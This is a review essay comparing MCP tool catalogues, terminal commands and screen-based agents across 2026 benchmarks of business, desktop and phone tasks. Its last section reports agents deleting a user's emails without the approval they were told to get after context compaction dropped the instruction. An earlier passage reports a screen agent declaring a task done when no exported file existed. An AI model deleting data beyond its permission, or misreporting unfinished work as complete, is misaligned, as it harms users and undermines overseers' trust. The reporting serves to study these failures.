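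Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026) shows how easily the effects of format get mixed up with those of catalogue length and server speed. The company gave Claude Sonnet 4 five read-only questions about a code repository, along with either GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, or GitHub's MCP server, which has 43 tools. The simplest question, about the repository's language and licence, used 1,365 tokens with `gh` and 44,026 with MCP. On a question that used 8,750 tokens with `gh`, MCP used only about four times as many, because most of its extra tokens came from the 43 tool descriptions, which take up the same number of tokens whatever the question. MCP also failed in seven of 25 runs, every time because the connection to GitHub's server timed out. Long catalogues and slow servers are real problems, but a company can fix both without giving up structured calls. Scalekit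 agrees and is building a gateway to do this.

### 729 tasks in business software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) makes a much more thorough case for the terminal. Its 729 tasks, such as ordering a laptop, filtering a list of incidents and creating an invoice, run on three platforms: ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support and internal requests (330 tasks); GitLab, which hosts code (192); and ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and sales (207).

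The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The tool agent had an MCP server for the platform, the web agent controlled a browser through Playwright, and the terminal agent had a shell and a file system. On ServiceNow, the terminal agent mostly used `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to call the platform's API. None of the agents had documentation in the main comparison. A program reset the platform before each task and checked the result against the platform's records.

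The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | Tool agent | Web agent | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

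The terminal and web agents completed about the same number of tasks with three of the four models, but the web agent cost two to eight times as much. The tool agent was cheap but scored 35 to 40 points below the terminal agent. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error is about 1.5 points on the full set of tasks.

None of the three was very dependable, though. ServiceNow's tasks come in 33 types, each with ten versions that differ in details such as names and dates. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 79% of the individual tasks, but it completed all ten versions for only 41% of the types. The tool agent didn't complete all ten versions of any type, whichever model it used.

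Bechard and colleagues all work at ServiceNow, which has a commercial interest in companies automating work on its platform. The choice of MCP servers is a more serious concern. They picked popular open-source servers and deliberately didn't improve them, because they wanted to test what a company would get off the shelf. The ServiceNow server came from an outside developer, and 11 of the 93 tools in its configuration file didn't exist. A test like this can reveal problems with existing catalogues, but it can't establish that using a catalogue is a bad approach in general.

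### Why seven tools did better than 83

The tool agent did worst on ServiceNow, where it had 83 tools and completed 12% to 19% of tasks, depending on the model. On GitLab it had 81 tools and completed 45% to 49%. It did best on ERPNext, where it had just seven tools and completed 56% to 69%, only 7 to 12 points behind the terminal agent.

One of the seven logs in, two look up the types of record and their fields, and one runs reports. The other three fetch, create and update records of any type. The tool that creates an invoice can therefore also create an employee or a customer. A call might look like this:

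```json
{ "name": "create_document",
  "arguments": { "doctype": "Customer",
                 "data": { "customer_name": "Acme",
                           "customer_group": "Retail" } } }
```

This was enough for the tool agent to match the terminal agent on tasks that involved creating records, the most common kind of ERPNext task. Across the 126 such tasks, the tool agent averaged 64.9%, the terminal agent 64.1% and the web agent 63.5%.

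The ServiceNow server has 15 tools for planning software projects and 12 for managing workflows, but none for ordering an item from the company's catalogue, which 90 of the 330 tasks required. In one of those tasks, the tool agent found the iPad Pro it was meant to order but couldn't order it, so it filed a support ticket. The terminal agent failed several times to place the same order, garbling the quotation marks in its request and trying addresses that didn't exist. Then it wrote the request to a file, found the right address and placed the order.

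Altogether, 210 of the ServiceNow tasks needed an operation the catalogue lacked. The GitLab server couldn't star a project or add a member to it, and the ERPNext server couldn't delete anything. Bechard and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the 444 tasks that all three agents could in principle do. The tool agent's success rate rose to between 52% and 60%, while the terminal agent's stayed between 73% and 79%.

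From those percentages, we can estimate how much of the gap comes from missing tools. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed about 290 more tasks than the tool agent. About 94 of them were among the 444 tasks that both agents could do, so the catalogue had no suitable tool for the other 196, or 68%. The same calculation gives 68% to 73% for the other three models.

Most of the remaining gap comes from ServiceNow. On the ServiceNow tasks that were possible for both agents, the tool agent completed 24% to 39% and the terminal agent 76% to 87%. On GitLab and ERPNext, the gap on such tasks was only 3 to 13 percentage points.

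The likely reason is that the ServiceNow tools were too narrow. An incident record has dozens of fields, but a tool such as `create_incident` may let the agent fill in only a handful, so the agent can't complete a task that requires any of the others. The server had tools for creating incidents, change requests and users, and 30 of the 50 form-filling tasks involved creating one of these. The tool agent still completed only 2% of the 50 on average, compared with 89% for the terminal agent.

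### One tool for the whole API

If the catalogue is the problem, an agent with a better tool should do well without a terminal. Bechard and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a single structured tool, `api_call`, which sends any request to the platform's API. Closing a ticket on the hypothetical help desk would look like this:

```json
{ "name": "api_call",
  "arguments": { "method": "PATCH",
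                 "path": "/tickets/1182",
                 "body": { "status": "closed",
                           "reason": "inactive" } } }
```

The agent had no shell or files and made its requests as ordinary JSON tool calls. With Sonnet 4.6, it completed 73.5% of the 729 tasks, slightly more than the terminal agent, and cost $0.15 per task instead of $0.56. With Opus 4.6, it completed 79.2% at $0.25 per task instead of $1.22. On ServiceNow, Sonnet's completion rate rose from 11.5% with 83 tools to 72.6% with one.

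An agent limited to structured calls did as well as one with a terminal once its tool could reach the whole API. This is the study's best evidence that the format wasn't the problem. Bechard and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to granularity, which slightly overstates what the experiment shows. Replacing the catalogue with `api_call` made the tools less narrow, but it also supplied every operation the catalogue had lacked, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The count of missing operations is better evidence on this question, and it suggests that coverage mattered more.

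A terminal still lets an agent write code that loops over 40 tickets or keeps a large response out of the model's context. An agent with `api_call` can't do either, but these tasks hardly test that difference because most need only a handful of requests.

A generic tool also depends on the model already knowing the API. Sonnet and Opus managed without documentation, probably because so much has been written about these platforms online. Official documentation made little difference to the terminal agent's overall score, but it raised Sonnet's score by 4.7 points on ERPNext, the least widely used of the three. An API that a company built for its own help desk would be even less familiar, so an agent would probably need either documentation or a catalogue with good descriptions.

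Like `execute_sql`, `api_call` also gives up much of the checking that makes structured tools attractive.

### Smaller models and larger catalogues

Bechard and colleagues also tested two weaker, open-weight models, and the terminal agent's lead was smaller. It completed 46% of tasks with Gemma-4-31B and 55% with Qwen-3.6-27B, against the tool agent's 23% and 32%. That is a lead of about 23 points, compared with 35 to 40 for the stronger models. The smaller lead gives some support to the idea that weak models may need a catalogue more, since they know less about the API and write worse commands.

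For much smaller models, a single generic tool can be a mistake. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can run on local hardware, ranging from 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters. They gave each model the same functions, grouped into tools in four ways. In the smart-home version, the model had eight single-purpose tools, such as `read_sensor`; four broader tools, such as `set_room_mode`; two tools, one for reading and one for making changes; or a single `smart_home` tool that took the desired operation as an argument.

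Across 81 scenarios, a set of four tools worked best. Task completion was 16.4% higher than with eight to ten narrow tools, and 33.6% higher than with a single tool. When the models had only one tool, they never called it in 28.2% of runs. A 3.2-billion-parameter model with well-chosen tools did better than a 20.9-billion-parameter model with poorly chosen ones.

Some of the four broader tools also combine several operations, which gave them an advantage besides their number. Preparing the house for the night takes eight calls with the narrow tools, three with the four broader ones and five with the single tool. A small model has fewer chances to go wrong in three calls. So this result doesn't really contradict the success of `api_call`, which relied on much stronger models that already knew how web APIs work, whereas a small model that has never seen the `smart_home` tool has to learn all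 its operations from one long description.

A large catalogue can help more than a small one. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) added tools to agents that were already using a browser on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. One collection averaged 437 tools per website, all taken from the sites' own APIs, and raised the success rates of all five models by 12 to 20 points. Another averaged 88 tools, which GPT-4o had written by packaging sequences of browser actions, and changed success rates by less than three points in either direction.

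Many of the automatically written tools did too much at once. For example, `search_and_mark_onsale` is useful only for that exact task, while a plain `search` tool would be useful in many. The models never called a large share of these tools. Lou and colleagues conclude that a catalogue should cover what people commonly want to do, with tools that combine well. ERPNext's seven tools meet that standard, and the 437 from the websites' APIs apparently do too.

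### The same operations in two formats

Isolating the effect of format requires offering the same operations as both structured tools and typed commands. *MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, Scale Labs, July 2026) did this by generating a command from each MCP tool's schema, so both versions ran the same operation on the same server. The CLI agent got a short note pointing to the program and could look up commands with `--help`.

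The 50 tasks take place in two simulated businesses. One has 113 tools and about 2,000 records, and its tasks mostly involve finding and updating particular items. The other has 140 tools and over 30,000 records, and its tasks require gathering evidence from many of them. The tasks are hard, usually needing 50 to 100 tool calls. A language model graded each run against 11 to 49 criteria that people had written.

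With Claude Opus 4.6, the better format depended on the amount of data. In the data-heavy business, the agent completed 17.7% of tasks with commands and 8.5% with MCP tools. In the lighter one, it completed 7.3% with commands and 11.8% with MCP tools. Hou and colleagues think that commands made the agent more likely to try a narrow search, look at the output and refine it. That is plausible, but the two businesses had only 50 tasks between them, so a few lucky runs could account for part of the reversal.

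The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off, which showed more clearly how commands can help. With reasoning off, the model completed almost no tasks in either format, but badly constructed queries caused it to fail 36% of the grading criteria with MCP and 23% with commands. With reasoning on, these failures fell to 16% with MCP and 10% with commands. Reasoning reduced the mistakes that commands had helped the model avoid, and its overall success was almost the same in both formats.

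The newer models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also did about equally well with either format. Their remaining failures came mostly from poor planning and from missing relevant records, which changing the call format can't fix.

Two other setups tested whether an agent benefits from having both formats. When Hou and colleagues gave agents every operation as both a tool and a command, the agents almost always used the MCP tools. In the other setup, which they call hybrid, the researchers assigned broad searches and listings to commands and kept targeted reads and all changes on MCP. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did significantly better with this fixed division than when it could choose. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all four setups gave similar results.

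Dividing the reported cost per run by the cost per completed task implies that Opus 4.8 completed about 15% of its runs with MCP and 14% with commands, while GPT-5.5 completed about 14% with MCP and 16% with commands. With four runs per task, chance could easily shift these figures by several points. The test can therefore rule out a gap like ServiceNow's, but not a modest advantage for one format.

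A stricter comparison found that format had large effects in weaker models. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested six models, none of them at the frontier, in text simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. A program translated MCP calls and typed commands into the same internal actions, so both formats allowed the same actions. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands in the household simulation, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands in the shopping simulation.

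The 37-point gap from formatting alone was an outlier. The median gap across the 18 combinations of model and simulation was about four points. Commands scored higher in ten combinations and MCP in eight, so neither format was reliably better. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which had the highest score in most comparisons, the gaps ranged from 0.5 to 3.8 points.

Some of the damage comes from a model choosing the right action but writing it incorrectly. After an error message, it may switch to another action instead of correcting the syntax. Shi and colleagues built a controller that makes the model commit to an action first, then lets it change only how the action is written. In the household simulation, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.0 points with MCP and 1.5 with commands. Developers whose model often makes malformed calls could try a similar controller before replacing the whole interface.

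Opus 4.6 provides the most direct comparison because it appears in both the enterprise study and the Scale Labs test. With an off-the-shelf tool catalogue, it scored almost 40 points lower than it did with a terminal. With one structured tool that reached the whole API, it scored half a point higher than with a terminal. When the commands and tools were exactly equivalent, the better format varied with the task. Most of the terminal's lead over catalogues is therefore explained by what the tools cover and how much each one lets the agent specify. Format can still matter a great deal for a weak model, but nobody can predict which format will suit it, and the effect seems to fade as models improve.

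### Which format costs less

Cost is a better reason to care about the format when success rates are equal, but there is no general winner there either. These are the costs for the two newer models in the test by Hou and colleagues:

| Model | Format | Turns per run | Cost per run | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | MCP | 16.0 | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | Commands | 42.2 | $3.52 | $25.10 |
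| GPT-5.5 | MCP | 22.0 | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Commands | 45.2 | $2.11 | $12.80 |

Commands took at least twice as many turns with both models, partly because the agents had to look up how to use them, and runs took 20% to 40% longer. But commands cost more only with Opus. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the harnesses. Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to a file. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which keeps them in the conversation and resends them on later turns. A developer could probably make MCP cheaper for GPT-5.5 by saving its results to files too.

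The GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues found even more variation. They gave agents one job, which included finding an issue, patching a file and opening a pull request, and ran it in seven harnesses with five models. In 13 cases, the same model completed the job in the same harness with both MCP and the command line. MCP used from 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as the command line in those cases, with a median of 0.93. Most of the ratios were too close to one to distinguish from the normal variation between runs. Overall, 16 of 19 runs succeeded in each format.

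The harness made a much larger difference. The median completed run took 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal harness without MCP support, and 288,808 in qwen-code, about 20 times as many. The number of tokens used with MCP also depended on the harness. Four harnesses sent all 44 of the GitHub server's tool descriptions with every request, and their MCP runs used a median of 216,986 tokens. Hermes, another harness, sent seven descriptions and fetched the others when needed, and its median was 70,836. Since only Hermes worked this way, its other features may explain part of the difference.

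An agent may also ignore the format being tested. In an earlier trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, only six of 21 runs with MCP tools attached used those tools exclusively, and telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. Some did the whole job in the shell, with the unused tool descriptions still in their context. Researchers who don't check for this could report the cost of using a mixture of interfaces as the cost of MCP.

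Companies can cut these costs without deciding which format is better. GitHub (2026) compared the tools in its automated workflows with the ones its agents called. Removing the unused tools cut 8 to 12 kilobytes from every call in its test workflows, without changing what the agents did. GitHub also replaced some MCP calls that only fetched data, such as the changes in a pull request, with calls to its command-line program.

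## Screen or commands for the same desktop and phone tasks

Bechard and colleagues' web agents and terminal agents completed about the same share of tasks on business platforms with an API. Desktop programs are harder to control with commands. An audio editor or a 3D modelling program may offer few commands or none, so someone has to build them before an agent can work without the screen.

### What a fair test holds fixed

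Suppose researchers want to compare an agent that renames three tracks in an audio editor by clicking with one that does it by typing commands. Both agents have to start from the same project file and get the same goal, in words that favour neither. An instruction that lists menu items, for example, mostly helps the agent that can see the menus. One program then has to check both results in the same way, ideally by reading the saved project.

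*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic judges with human judgments of 120 finished desktop runs. A program that read the application's data agreed with the people on 113 runs. A language model that read the record of actions and screenshots agreed on only 95, partly because a screenshot can hide a small mistake, such as putting two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

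The hardest part of designing the test is deciding which actions each agent may take. If the screen agent can open a terminal, or the command-line agent can rewrite the project file with Python, the test no longer compares clicks with commands. But strict rules make the agents less like the ones people use, which can often both click and run commands.

Even a careful test can favour one side through its choice of tasks. *CLI-Anything* (2026), which describes a system for giving desktop programs command-line interfaces, argues that if code can check a piece of work, code can often produce it too. Benchmarks like these mostly contain work that code can check. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because a program couldn't fully verify them. A program can't easily check, for example, whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. Work that depends on how things look is therefore probably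 less common in these tests than in an office.

### 440 tasks, by screen and by skill

*GUI vs. CLI* reports a test of this kind with 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. It starts from OpenComputer's tasks, rewrites the instructions to describe only the result, removes tasks that make sense in only one interface and adds others to keep the set balanced. An agent completes a task only if the final state passes every check.

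The command-line agents use skills from CLI-Anything. They can inspect files with ordinary shell commands, but they can make changes only with a skill or an application command recommended in a skill.

GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent and completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%, even though it had the newer model. The gap is wider when the same model is on both sides, although commands are always faster:

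| Model | Screen | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% (456 seconds) | 24.3% (254 seconds) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% (346 seconds) | 24.3% (249 seconds) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% (245 seconds) | 25.2% (209 seconds) |

The next table compares the best screen agent with the best command-line agent by kind of work, starting where the screen agent had the largest lead. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the command-line agent's results after the researchers repaired its skills.

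| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Skills, GPT-5.5 | Repaired skills, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Communication (Zoom) | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
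| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3D models | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The researchers think the screen works best when an application's menus and buttons already guide the user through the job, and commands work best when the result is structured data. A diagram file, for example, is mostly a list of shapes, labels and connections. When the task was to make a four-page diagram of a software system, every command-line agent succeeded and every screen agent failed. The opposite happened when the agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, an audio editor. The screen agents used the ordinary menus, while the skill available to the command-line agents didn't reliably save the labels in the project.

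The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks in the table, because GPT-5.5 was tested only with the command line. When the same model is tested with both interfaces, commands are clearly better only for game development, the two are nearly even for visual design, and the screen is better for documents and video. On 3D modelling, GPT-5.4 does 14 points better with commands, but both Claude models do about 22 points better with the screen.

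### Missing commands and unfinished workflows

To find out why the agents failed, the researchers read 80 failed runs from the best agent on each side. Gaps in the skills caused 93.8% of the command-line failures. Either the skills had no command for the job, or a command didn't work as documented.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to change the labels of four objects in FreeCAD, a 3D modelling program. The skill tried to read FreeCAD's file as if it were in the skill's own format, and crashed. The agent found no other command that could change a label, so it declared the task impossible. A script using FreeCAD's Python interface might have changed the labels, but the rules didn't let the agent write one.

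The other command-line failures involved defaults that the graphical interface would have supplied. In one task, an agent had to add a sphere to a FreeCAD model and label it "Planet". It also used "Planet" as the object's internal name, but FreeCAD's menus would have named it "Sphere". The checker looked for an object named "Sphere" and didn't find one. The instruction hadn't specified an internal name, so this check arguably favoured agents that used the graphical interface.

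When GPT-5.4 used the screen, 61.3% of its failures were workflow failures, in which it skipped a confirmation, did things in the wrong order or stopped too early. On the four-page diagram, a long workflow, screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages, labels or connections still missing. The other 38.7% of GPT-5.4's failures were navigation failures, in which it couldn't find the right control. One agent had to blur the user's background in Zoom, but virtual backgrounds were still turned off in the settings file at the end.

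Some screen agents also stopped without checking their work. In another Audacity task, one agent created three labels at the right times, used an export dialog and declared the job done, but there was no exported file.

Not knowing the steps doesn't seem to be the main reason screen agents fail. Explicit instructions for 176 tasks, including which menus to open and which dialogs to confirm, cut GPT-5.4's average time from 397 seconds to 315 but raised its success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%. The model still had to find each control and keep track of its place in a long sequence.

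### Why 69.3% is an upper bound

The researchers next estimated how much the missing commands had reduced performance. The existing skills could reliably produce the result required for only 37.6% of the benchmark's checks. Codex with GPT-5.5 then repaired or added commands until the skills could satisfy every check, and with these repaired skills it completed 69.3% of the tasks.

That figure is an upper bound on what better skills would add, because the repairs used the checker's requirements. For example, if a check required a label track in an Audacity file, the repaired skill had to write one in exactly the form the check could read. A developer building commands for a real office doesn't know in advance which details future tasks will need. The figure isn't a limit on what commands can achieve in general, because a better model or an agent that can write its own code might do more.

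It also isn't a fair comparison with the screen's 59.1%, which came from an older model without similar help.

With the repairs, the agent completed 93 more tasks, 64 of them in audio, graphics debugging, and notes and references. Web and spreadsheet tasks didn't improve. Even though its skills now covered every check, the agent still failed 31% of all tasks, so it must often have chosen the wrong commands or combined them badly.

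### When the agent can also write code

Wei and colleagues ran an earlier comparison with looser rules. They kept 343 OpenComputer tasks in 14 programs that seemed suitable for the command line. Their command-line agent could use Bash and Python as well as CLI-Anything's skills.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
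| Claude Sonnet 4.6, commands and code | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

When both agents used Sonnet 4.6, the screen agent completed about 20 more tasks, but the command-line agent was more than four times as fast. Chance could explain some of the difference in success. Dividing each agent's average time by its success rate gives 210 seconds per completed task with commands and 852 with the screen. This makes commands attractive when a program can detect failures and someone or something else can handle them.

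Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points lower with commands than with the screen in *GUI vs. CLI*, where it had only skills, and six points lower here, where it could also write code. Being able to write code probably explains much of the narrower gap, because both studies used the same skill system and related tasks. But neither study ran the same tasks under both sets of rules. Sonnet's screen score was 49.1% in one study and 73.0% in the other, so the task sets clearly weren't equally hard.

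*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much ready-made skills matter. It tested three kinds of agent on 676 Mac tasks. One could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. OpenClaw had a shell, skills and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications. AgentS3 divided the work among several agents and had no skills. The table compares the screen-only agent with OpenClaw, separating tasks that a skill covered from those that no skill covered.

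| Model | Skill exists: screen | Skill exists: OpenClaw | No skill: screen | No skill: OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 89.4% | 16.2% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 80.6% | 13.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 77.9% | 45.6% | 33.8% |

All three models did better with OpenClaw when a skill existed. Without one, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher using the screen, while the other two still did far better with OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 was by far the best of the three at using the screen, so the right choice depends on the model's strengths as well as the task. OpenClaw can also take screenshots, so its results don't come from commands alone.

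### Phones without the screen

A developer can control an Android phone by typing commands through the Android Debug Bridge. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents that used only these commands with agents that tapped the screen. In one example, deleting a file took seven steps on the screen and three with commands: listing the folder, deleting the file and listing the folder again.

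The researchers then wrote a suite of 45 tasks. Every command-line agent did better than every screen agent, overall and in each of the five categories:

| Category | Example | Screen agents | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk changes | Delete every installer file in Downloads | 33–57% | 73–77% |
| Several conditions | List expenses above the user's average | 20–40% | 57–87% |
| Totals and rankings | Find this month's top three expense categories | 10–43% | 80–83% |
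| Work across apps | See who texted during yesterday's meetings | 0–11% | 26–48% |
| Hidden device state | List the apps that can use the phone's location | 17% | 44–56% |

Overall, the command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of the tasks and the screen agents 22% to 33%. But Gu and colleagues built the suite to show this advantage. They chose tasks that phone apps handle badly and confirmed that each could be completed with commands, but didn't require that each could also be completed by tapping. The screen agents also used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while two of the three command-line agents used Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.3 Codex.

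The difference in models doesn't fully explain the result. The third command-line agent used a weaker model, MiniMax M2.7, and completed 57.2% of AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 ordinary phone tasks. GUI-Owl, the best screen agent tested, completed 69.3%. But on the new suite, the MiniMax agent completed 66.7% and GUI-Owl 33.3%.

On ordinary phone tasks, the best agents of each kind are much closer in score. Opus 4.7 with commands completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld, 2.5 points more than GUI-Owl. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that often span several apps, it completed 51.9% and GUI-Owl 43.2%. Other developers have reported higher scores for their own screen agents, 77.6% on AndroidWorld and 52.1% on MobileWorld, but haven't released the code Gu and colleagues would need to check those results.

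The command-line agents' lead on MobileWorld might not carry over to a real phone, because they had tools for querying databases and running commands on the servers behind the simulated apps. A customer's agent wouldn't have such access to a real shop's servers. If the aim is to compare ways of using a phone, giving agents this access breaks the rule about permitted actions.

Commands also couldn't complete 13 of the AndroidWorld tasks and 16 of the MobileWorld tasks at all. These included copying details from a photographed receipt, drawing freehand, taking a picture and reading a shopping-cart total that only the app displayed.

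### Which interface suits which task

The results conflict less than the headline scores suggest, because studies use "commands" to mean different things. An agent limited to a fixed set of commands can get stuck when the one it needs is missing. An agent that can write code can often work around a missing command, so it performs nearly as well as an agent using the screen on the desktop tasks and better on jobs such as totalling expenses.

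In *GUI vs. CLI*, agents did better on spreadsheets with the screen than with skills, even after the repairs. But Epoch AI's review of OSWorld's desktop tasks found that Python scripts could replace much of the clicking in about 30% of them, particularly the spreadsheet tasks, and that another 15% needed only a terminal. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave screen agents extra commands, including ones that use the office software's own scripting interface. GPT-5.5's success rate on spreadsheets rose from 83.0% to 91.5%, a gain of only about four tasks.

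*HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to use both interfaces and rewarded it for using commands on tasks where trial runs had shown an advantage. The agent used commands for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and 86% when editing content, but it used the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome. It also preferred the screen, by 58% to 42%, for adjusting the position of things. These choices hint at which interface suits each kind of task, but they don't prove that the other would have done worse.

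Agents limited to either the screen or commands usually fail at long tasks that need both visual work and commands. On such tasks, *WeaveBench* (2026) reports success rates of at most 1.8% with the screen alone and 3.5% with commands alone. A newer agent, *CUA-Master*, scored 6.6 with the screen and 11.5 with commands on the same benchmark.

The table below combines these results. Most come from models released in the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer models are considerably better at using a screen, so the outcome could change where the results are close.

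| Kind of task | Better interface | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work on business platforms with an API | Similar success, but commands cost less | Strong: four models attempted the same 729 tasks |
| Interpreting photos, drawing freehand, using the camera | Screen | Strong: Gu and colleagues found no command-line solution |
| Bulk changes, complex filters and totals | Commands with code | Moderate: the gaps are large, but the researchers chose tasks that favour commands |
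| Presentations and websites without a suitable API | Screen | Moderate against fixed skills, weak against unrestricted code |
| Game development | Commands | Moderate: three models agree, but on only 19 tasks in one program |
| Long jobs that need visual work and commands | Neither alone | Moderate: results are very low, but on tasks that researchers designed to need both |
| Spreadsheets | Code, or the screen if the agent has only fixed skills | Weak: the gain from code is small and comes from agents that also had the screen |
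| Files and system settings | Commands | Weak: it rests mainly on one agent's choices and six phone tasks |
| Diagrams and image editing | Commands, slightly | Weak: results are nearly even when the model is the same |
| Ordinary phone tasks | No clear winner | Weak: the two sides used different models |

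## Where state is kept and how errors are recovered

Most of the tests so far start an agent on a clean copy of the software and score the result. In an office, a laptop can go to sleep or a server can stop responding halfway through a job, and the agent then has to work out what it has already done. How hard that is depends on where the interface keeps its state.

### What survives an interruption

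With structured tool calls, the help desk's server holds the tickets, and the conversation holds what the agent has learned about them and any identifiers that link one call to the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these identifiers explicit handles and notes that the model can combine them across tools. The drawback, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, is that developers must decide who owns each handle, how long it lasts and what cleans it up, because no session timeout does this for them.

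An agent that writes code keeps its state in variables and files. *Quine* (2026), which runs agents as ordinary Unix processes, distinguishes three lifetimes for state. Process memory disappears when the process ends, environment variables pass to child processes as copies, and files outlast both. So a crash destroys the variable `stale`, which holds 40 tickets, but not a file called `stale.json`.

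An agent-computer interface keeps a little more state, such as which file is open, which lines the viewer shows and which edits the agent has made. Losing the view does little harm because the agent can reopen the file, and the edits are on disk.

State is most scattered in a graphical interface. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists browser tabs, cookies, windows, clipboard contents, terminal sessions and network connections among the things a full copy of a desktop has to include. On the help desk, the state might also include a filter, a half-typed message and a dialog waiting for an answer. A screenshot shows only some of this. For example, it doesn't show what is on the clipboard or that the login expired a minute ago.

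### An open interpreter and a browser login

With a persistent interpreter, an agent doesn't have to reload the same data every turn. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit with a packing puzzle in which the agent inspects items with hidden attributes, records what it finds and picks the most valuable set under a weight limit. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples in which variables kept their values between turns, then tested it on 25 puzzles.

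With a limit of 80 tool calls per turn, the agent reached 77% of the best possible value when the interpreter kept its variables between turns. When the interpreter wiped them after every turn, the agent reached 61% and used 4.4 times as many tokens, because it kept rebuilding its records. With a limit of 25 calls, it scored 66% when the variables were kept and 7% when they were wiped. In the wiped runs, the agent would get partway through its inspections, lose the record and start again, so 96% of its inspections were repeats.

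Part of that collapse comes from training. A second copy of the model, trained on examples with a resetting interpreter, reached 51% with resets and only 23% when variables persisted (at 80 calls per turn). An agent has to recognize that its variables are still available, and even then it may lose track of them. *CaveAgent* (2026) found that some models managed saved state less accurately over 40 turns.

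State can also be kept somewhere the agent doesn't check. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which it calls impersonation. The terminal agent that Bechard and colleagues tested sent a request to what seemed to be the right API address and received HTTP 200, the standard code for success, but nothing had changed because impersonation depends on cookies in the browser session. A script would have had to capture those cookies and send them back, which none of the agents worked out. The terminal agent scored 0% on the impersonation tasks, which make up ten of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, while the web agent needed two clicks. The terminal agent could have detected the failure by asking the platform which user it was acting as.

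### When the harness shortens the conversation

When a long job outgrows the model's context window, many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Goldman (2026) reported that in February an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. In a post quoted by Willison, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

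Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar job 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary produced by compaction kept the instruction to get approval in only 25 sessions, and the agent broke it in two of those (8%). In the other 75 sessions, it deleted emails without approval in 28 (37%). The loss of the instruction therefore caused most of the unapproved deletions, but not all of them.

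Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues raised this above 90% by extracting the user's constraints into a separate list and adding it to every summary.

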